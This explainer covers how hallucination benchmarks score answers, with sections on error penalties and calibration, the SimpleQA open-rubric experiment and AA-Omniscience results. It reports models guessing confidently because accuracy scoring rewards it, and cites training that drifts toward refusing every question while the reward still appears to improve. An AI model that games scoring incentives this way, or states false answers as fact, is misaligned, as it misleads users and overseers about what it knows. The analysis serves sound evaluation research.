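# Why benchmark-based fixes for hallucination leave models overconfident elsewhere, and why not every answer can be checked automatically

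## What hallucination benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a huge body of text and use them to write more text. Most of their answers read well, including the false ones, so a reader who does not know the subject often cannot tell which are false. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations and count them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers compare models by these scores and train new models to raise them, so the scoring rule influences how later models behave.

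A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the kinds of question in a benchmark can still give confident false answers to other kinds. Automatic checking can't fully solve this problem, because for many questions a program has nothing to check the answer against.

### Hallucination, abstention, calibration, overconfidence

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example in which researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

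Much of the research ignores the "presents as fact" part. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include wrong answers that the model hedged as well as ones it stated as fact. For example, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Its grading rules mark an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the stored answer in any way,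 even when the model adds that it is not totally sure. Kim and colleagues would classify such a hedged answer as expressed uncertainty.

An abstention is an answer that makes no claim about the question, such as "I don't know" in reply to a request for a stranger's birthday. A model may abstain for two different reasons. One is that nobody could answer the question as asked, because it lacks a necessary detail or has no basis. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that much of the existing work deals with such questions. The other is that the model doesn't know the answer, which is the only reason to abstain on the short-answer benchmarks, since their questions have known answers.

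A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In the same way, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, for instance when it states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time. A model can also be overconfident without stating a percentage, by answering questions it should have declined to answer.

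Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and separately asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most frequent answer appeared. The models overstated their confidence when they gave a percentage. By the repetition measure, one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, was roughly calibrated.

Two summary numbers are common, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses versions of both. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The invented model that states 90% and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error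 of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. If it stated 60% for the same answers, its calibration error would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.24. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a similar calibration error, 0.318, for a real model answering questions with retrieved documents, with many of the wrong answers at confidences above 0.8.

### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate depends on the denominator, and benchmarks use different ones.

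*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. The invented set has no partly correct answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses longer answers in conversations. It breaks each answer into separate claims and divides the number of false or unsupported claims by the number of claims that could be checked. Applying this measure to the invented set requires one more assumption, the number of claims per answer. The last two rows of the table use one and five.

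| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers / all questions | 50/100 = 50% |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions | 20 |
| Hallucination rate over answers not correct | wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstentions) | 30/50 = 60% |
| Hallucination rate over checked claims, one claim per answer | false claims / checked claims | 30/80 = 37.5% |
| The same, five claims per answer, one of them false in each wrong answer | false claims / checked claims | 30/400 = 7.5% |

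So the same model, with the same 30 mistakes, has a hallucination rate of 60%, 37.5% or 7.5%. The 60% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 60% of the time and abstained the rest, not that most of its answers are false.

This rate can be high even when a model makes few mistakes. A model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100%, although it made a third as many mistakes as the first model. Its net score of 80 reflects its performance better. But a model that abstains on every question gets the same net score, zero, as one that gets half the questions right and half wrong. The rate over claims ignores abstentions, since "I don't know" contains no claim, and a model can lower it by surrounding each doubtful statement with several safe ones.

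### Error penalties

Accuracy scoring gives zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can therefore guess a date, with a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and lose nothing if it is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state the general result that abstaining is never the best response under any grading that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

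An error penalty changes this. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. That is more than zero only if p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is t. With L = 3 it is 0.75, and a model that answers at 60% confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering pays. Accuracy is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero. The net score has L = 1 and a threshold of one half.

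Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule turned round. (Their preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3.)

This calculation assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The overconfident model described above, which states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time, would answer because its stated confidence is well above the 0.75 threshold, and it would lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Over many questions, the penalty reveals this kind of overconfidence, which an accuracy score doesn't show. Using the same penalty in training can make a model answer less often, at least on questions like those in the training set.

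Ideally, the penalty L would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this varies with the problem, the application and the user. A wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Training with a fixed penalty also fits a model to only one confidence threshold, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that changing the penalty then generally requires retraining or another model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question itself how errors and abstentions will be scored, as some national exams with negative marking do. Such a question has an open rubric. One model can then in principle do best at every threshold, because it can read how confident it needs to be. If the rule is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one when the penalty is harsh but not when it is mild, so neither is better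 in general.

### Covered and uncovered questions

None of these formulas corrects for the choice of questions. A score is an average over the questions a benchmark's makers chose, and they choose with grading in mind. SimpleQA includes only questions with a single answer that would not change over time. AA-Omniscience requires short, exact answers such as dates, names and numbers. These rules are sensible, but they exclude questions with several acceptable answers, requests for an explanation, and anything that takes a conversation to settle. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that is good at short factual answers is also good at long ones. Jackson and colleagues likewise warn against applying their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability to other sets of questions.

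Social scientists call this a problem of external validity, which is how far a finding holds for other people, places and times. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the term to AI evaluations, where the outputs and the human raters in a laboratory can differ from those in actual use.

Call the kinds of question that a benchmark samples, in subject and format, its covered domain. If w is the share of a model's real use that falls outside it, then

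overall error = (1 − w) × error on covered questions + w × error on uncovered questions.

Suppose a benchmark covers 60% of the questions a model is asked, and the model gets 4% of those wrong and 40% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 40% = 18.4%, but the benchmark measures only the 4% on covered questions.

A larger benchmark of the same kind does not help much. The sampling error on the 4% is about ±1.2 percentage points with 1,000 covered questions and ±0.4 with 10,000, but the 40% remains as unknown as before. Someone who has only the benchmark and knows w can conclude only that the overall error lies between 2.4% (no errors outside the benchmark) and 42.4% (every answer outside it is wrong). In practice w is also uncertain, because estimating it requires a sample of the questions people actually ask.

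Training on the covered questions has the same limit. Even if it removed every covered error, the overall error rate would still be 16%. Training could also raise the overall rate. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) finds that when training data concentrate on a narrow range, performance on tasks that resemble the benchmark may improve while performance outside that range declines. If the covered error rate fell from 4% to 1% and the uncovered rate rose from 40% to 46%, the error rate on the benchmark would fall by three quarters, but the overall rate would rise to 19%.

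Those numbers are invented, but gaps this wide do occur. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, an older benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. On their own benchmark, HalluHard, which uses conversations about law, research, medicine and code, the best configuration they tested had a rate of about 30%. The models and checking methods differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

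Wording also makes the border of a covered domain less clear than the formula suggests. Kim and colleagues gave the models 30 paraphrases of each question, none of which added information. The models got some of the questions they had missed right under at least one other wording or setting, but got others wrong under all of them. A benchmark that includes each question only once, in one wording, doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error, although the first may need only a better prompt and the second probably needs knowledge that the model cannot reach.

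Giving more weight to the benchmark questions that resemble real use can correct part of the mismatch. The estimator in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* does this and adds a model's predicted ratings for the target setting. But reweighting can't help where the benchmark has no questions of the relevant kind, and predictions about such questions rely on the assumption that they follow the same pattern as the others.

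### What a checker checks against

The direct way to measure a model's error on answers that benchmarks don't cover is to check those answers. Having people check everything a model writes would be too slow and expensive, so the obvious alternative is an automatic checker, which is a program, often a language model, that judges whether an answer is right.

Such a program always checks an answer against some set of facts, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference world. The paper's opening example shows how the verdict can depend on which reference world is used. A model reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one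 who studies general knowledge would call it true.

In practice the reference is usually an answer key, a source, a test or a proof. With an answer key, the checker only has to compare two short texts, but somebody has to answer every question beforehand, and some of those answers will be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that SimpleQA has an error rate of around 3%. With a source, the checker can judge answers that nobody anticipated. Fan and colleagues require models to cite their sources, and their judge looks up the cited page to check that it exists and supports the claim. A claim can pass this check and still be false, because the source may be mistaken.

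For computer code, the reference can be a test that runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Such a test does not show whether the program works on other inputs. Proof checkers give the strongest assurance because they confirm, step by step, that a conclusion follows from stated axioms by stated rules. But someone must first write the claim and the proof in a formal language, and the checker cannot verify that the formal claim matches the original question.

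Many claims cannot be checked against a reference. Liu and colleagues label a claim true, false or unknown, using "unknown" when the reference does not settle it. Their example is the population of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. Forecasts, private facts and much everyday advice are also unknown in this sense. HalluHard calculates its hallucination rate only over claims that the judge could verify, so the rate can be low however many of the excluded claims are wrong.

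Checking every answer would bring w down to zero, but the missing references are only part of the obstacle. For some classes of questions, no single program can answer every question correctly, even though each is stated exactly and has a definite answer. Logicians call these classes undecidable. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A model can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database of fixed questions and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. An automatic checker can also abstain, but the answers it abstains on remain unchecked.

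## SimpleQA and the proposal to reward admitting ignorance

An error penalty discourages careless guessing, but most benchmarks have none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this omission helps explain why hallucinations persist, and proposes new scoring rules for the benchmarks that developers watch most closely. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises the 2025 preprint that supplied the penalty formula above. Kalai and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which also created SimpleQA, the benchmark in their experiment.

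### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. One asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup (the answer is Wout Weghorst). According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT model with a grading prompt compares each reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" grade helps distinguish a model that guesses from one that abstains.

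Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on the full set. They gave each model the question alone, then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The net scores in the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
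| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

Given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made more than three and a half times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often, not from knowing more. (OpenAI's summary of the preprint uses figures from a different run, but they show the same pattern.) One added instruction was enough to remove GPT-5-mini's caution, raising its share of wrong answers from 21% to 77% (last row).

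Accuracy was not meant to be SimpleQA's main score, though developers often report it that way. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a guide to running the benchmark, also lists an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. GPT-5-mini has the higher F-score when given only the question, by 23.4 to 20.9. But the F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing, because one more attempt raises it whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. GPT-5-mini would therefore gain from any guess with a better than 12% chance of being right.

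### Why pretraining leads to errors

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces such answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. False statements in that text cause some errors, but the paper's theorem shows that errors would occur even if every statement in it were true. The proof compares the task of writing a valid text with the task of recognising one.

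Take a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E contain an error, and assume that the training text includes only valid ones. Now make up a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count its verdict as "valid" when that probability is above 1/E and as "error" otherwise. Then

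error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the two possible mistakes separately. If the model gives a false text a probability above 1/E, that text adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, but the model writes it at least 1/E of the time, which is twice as much. The other mistake is to give a valid text too low a probability. Valid texts below the cut-off make up at most V/E of the model's output in total. If the model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training text (that is, if δ is small), most of the low-probability texts it produces must be false.

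For example, suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday and the model always answers with a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. Because this is below the cut-off of 1/364, the model classifies every date as an error and so misclassifies all the valid items, which make up half the test. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

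The theorem's lower limit on a model's error rate depends heavily on δ, which compares the model's probabilities with the training text at a single cut-off. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, but it doesn't involve the confidence a model states. They expect δ to be small after pretraining because otherwise multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements. Later stages of training have other goals and can make δ large. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and if the training text usually gives an answer, its δ is so large that the theorem sets no lower limit on its error rate. The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models and doesn't settle whether finished models must hallucinate.

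The version of the theorem for models that answer questions also assumes that the training text contains dialogues whose questions follow the same distribution as users' questions. The preprint calls this assumption unrealistic and says to expect more errors when a model faces questions unlike those it has seen. Its example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and which some models may get wrong.

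The theory also treats truth only as a label. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement in the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The newer theorem labels texts as valid or false directly, but it still assumes that the training data contains no false ones.

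### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates the error rate on facts that follow no pattern, using the training data. It assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

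Singletons can be used to estimate how much is missing from the training data. If 20% of the examples concern people who appear only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next example will concern someone who has not appeared at all. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Training gives the model no information about an absent person's birthday, so the supplementary proofs to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treat the date as if it were drawn after training. A pretrained model with a small δ answers such questions about as often as the training text would, and nearly always gets them wrong.

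Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact statement is weaker. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of zero and a million training examples, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7%. With 100 million examples it is 18%. For large training sets the bound is close to the best possible, because the authors also describe a model with a δ of zero whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses or abstains in the same proportion as the training text.

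Kalai and colleagues cite a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relation. But the bound is only a minimum, and some frequent hallucinations have other causes. National capitals appear often in training text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Published papers also tend to be mentioned several times, on web pages and in other papers' references, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

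The paper's clearest example of a poor model is an old-fashioned one that predicts each word from only the two before it. Such a model makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, the model must get at least half the endings ("her mind", "his mind") wrong, however much text it is trained on.

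### What the leading benchmarks reward

Later training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining has left it guessing, and many techniques reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little reason to use these techniques, because accuracy scoring always favours a guess over "I don't know".

To find out how common such scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, most of which they looked at in June 2025. The benchmarks include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and a very difficult exam across dozens of fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

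The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6. The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, also has tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer, but none of them is among the five on its main leaderboard.

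Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, while one that gets every answer right and states 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) looked at four benchmarks and found that none rewards abstaining. On the two with multiple-choice questions, even a random guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper also cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model can lose a point for giving the right answer.

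Kalai and colleagues argue that adding one good hallucination benchmark has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. Suppose a developer averages ten benchmarks, nine scored by accuracy and one by the net score. On a fifth of the questions in each, the model is 30% sure of its answer and is right 30% of the time. Guessing on those questions adds 6 points to each of the nine accuracy scores and takes 8 points off the net score, so the average rises by 4.6 points. Guessing would stop raising the average only if the tenth benchmark's penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 4.3 times the credit for a right one.

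This explains why a developer might prefer a model that guesses, but the survey doesn't measure how often developers act on that preference. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

### The open-rubric experiment

"Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations" proposes adding error penalties to the mainstream benchmarks and stating them in the question, which makes the rubric open. To see how this would affect a developer's choice, the paper tested whether a simple technique against hallucination would raise or lower the scores of four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A copy of the notes on reproducing the experiments lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

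In this technique, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and replies "I don't know" if they don't. The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check.

Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with only the question in the prompt, and again with the scoring rule added, for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompt expressed the rule as a reward for abstaining. For a penalty of 3, for example, it offered 75% credit for abstaining, full credit for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which creates the same incentives as the penalty. The results were then converted to the penalty scale, on which abstaining earns zero. The table gives the mean score per question, first without and then with the consistency check.

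| Model | Question alone, penalty 0 | Question alone, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

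The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. The check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a technique that removes between a third and two thirds of the errors. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave matching false answers, which a consistency check cannot catch.

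When the rule was stated, the technique helped all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining made no sense, the technique instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore come from better guessing, not more abstention. A penalty of 1 favours the technique even when the model doesn't know about the penalty (second column), so the penalty itself supplies most of the incentive. Stating the penalty lets the model adapt, and baseline scores at a penalty of 1 rose by between 0.03 and 0.20 when it was stated.

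For the question alone, the scores at the higher penalties can be calculated from the same table, because the answers stay the same and only the deduction for errors changes. Rounding may shift these scores by up to 0.03 at a penalty of 3 and up to 0.09 at a penalty of 9.

| Model | Question alone, penalty 3 | Question alone, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 → 0.34 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
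| GPT-5 | −0.83 → 0.00 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 → −0.09 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 → −0.26 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

Low scores were expected here because the models had not been told about the penalty. But when the prompt stated the rule, all four baseline scores were still negative at penalties of 3 and 9, and each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it had been offered 75% credit for abstaining. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The models responded to the rule, since with one exception they abstained more as the penalty rose, but they overestimated how often they were right.

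The choice of questions may exaggerate this overconfidence. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes a 1,000-question version of the benchmark, notes that the original questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-4. If newer models tend to get the same questions wrong, even a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on average across all questions would look overconfident on these.

### How far the fix reaches

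About three quarters of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are dates, people, numbers or places. The original SimpleQA has similar questions, and the experiment used no other benchmark. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how scoring rules reward or penalize one technique on short factual questions, but weak evidence about anything else. The consistency check needs no answer key, so a developer could apply it to legal or medical questions, but the experiment doesn't show how many errors it would catch there.

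People also rarely attach a scoring rule to their questions, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without one are closer to real use. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry expects the model to know that a wrong answer is dangerous. Kalai and colleagues note that a benchmark with a hidden penalty suited to each question could test that judgement, which a stated penalty makes unnecessary, although setting such penalties would be difficult. Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions when given no rule and on under 2% when told to guess. A good score under stated penalties doesn't guarantee caution when the user states none.

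The experiment also changed only the prompts, so it leaves open whether a model trained or selected under the new rules would become more cautious. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives conditions under which using the penalty directly as a training reward makes a model drift towards refusing every question. One condition is that answering every question loses points on average, as it would for these four models on SimpleQA at a penalty of 3 or more. As the model abstains more, it tries fewer answers, which weakens the signal that could teach it to answer again. Its average reward still rises towards zero, so the training appears to be working.

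The same paper finds that a common training step can cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers. The step compares several replies to one question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If seven of eight replies abstain and one answers, that answer's rescaled reward is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the original penalty was 1, 3 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever its confidence exceeds 50%, instead of the intended 75% or 90%. The paper proposes having the model always report its confidence, rewarding it for accurate reports, and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

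Pressure to guess comes from training as well as from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, can score long, confident answers above accurate ones, and that using another language model as the grader makes this worse. New rules for public leaderboards would not correct a developer's private reward model.

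Because any single benchmark is narrow, Kalai and colleagues propose rescoring the mainstream ones. Their preprint uses SWE-bench as its example. At present a faulty software patch and an admission of failure both score zero, and a stated penalty for errors would make the faulty patch score lower. If benchmarks in mathematics, science and the other fields that leaderboards cover did the same, developers could no longer raise the main scores by guessing, and the incentive to admit ignorance would reach far more subjects than a special hallucination test could. Some developers have begun to penalise errors. The *Nature* paper cites a net score from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results. That score has a fixed penalty of 1 for each error, which the paper describes as wrong for many uses but arguably better than no penalty.

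Some evidence suggests that habits learned on benchmarks carry over to other tasks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a result by Yin in which training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led to hallucinations about software tools. The paper's explanation is that the training rewarded the model for always producing a number and never for declining, so the model kept answering on tasks where it should have declined. A habit of abstaining might carry over in the same way, but this would need to be tested separately.

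Even rescoring every benchmark would cover only questions that can be graded. Each of the ten benchmarks in the survey relies on an answer key, a program that runs tests or a language model acting as judge. The penalty applies only when the grading method detects the error, and Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics. Their scoring also counts each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no suitable grade for "I would guess 1912, but check" or for a biography with one false date among thirty true ones.

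## AA-Omniscience and how its leaders score on other tests

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its questions are short and factual, like SimpleQA's, but cover professional subjects, and its main measure is the net score. Results since then show how far models have stopped guessing on such questions, and a few other tests give some idea of whether the same models have become more careful elsewhere.

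### Questions and grading

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly for their economic importance, since together they account for 44% of US wages. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

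OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. They acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour OpenAI's own models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are from the US and the UK.

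The model under test has no documents or search tools. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It isn't told the size of the penalty for wrong answers, so the rubric is only partly disclosed.

A second model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grader's instructions count an openly uncertain guess as not attempted. One example is a reply saying that the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggesting two philosophers, one of whom is correct. SimpleQA is stricter about hedging, so a model that often hedges may look more reliable on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA even if it behaves the same way on both.

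### Scores since November 2025

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

The table shows how some of the leading models reached their scores on version 1. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others.

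| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong, as a share of the rest | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | about 0* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53%* | 80–90%* | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86%* | 20 |
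| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | at most 56%* | at most 52%* | 33 |

Claude 4.1 Opus led when the benchmark launched because it guessed less than GPT-5 and Grok 4, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it, even though Gemini usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it didn't answer correctly. Its accuracy was high enough to make up for this, at 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

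Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gained another 20 points, almost entirely by giving fewer wrong answers. It was not among the three most accurate models in Jackson and colleagues' April results, so its accuracy was at most 56%. Since its net score was 33, it got at most about 23% of the questions wrong, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5 was at least as accurate but still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

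Small changes in scores between dates mean little, because Artificial Analysis has twice replaced the model that grades the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% in November to 56% in April, possibly because of the first replacement.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Artificial Analysis measured Argon's hallucination rate at 15%, the lowest among leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each had a rate of 54%.

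### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had published with version 1. It also corrected some questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

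The results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) put a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first by net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of the rest | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66%* | at most 53%* | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most about 48%* | 4% | at most 46* |

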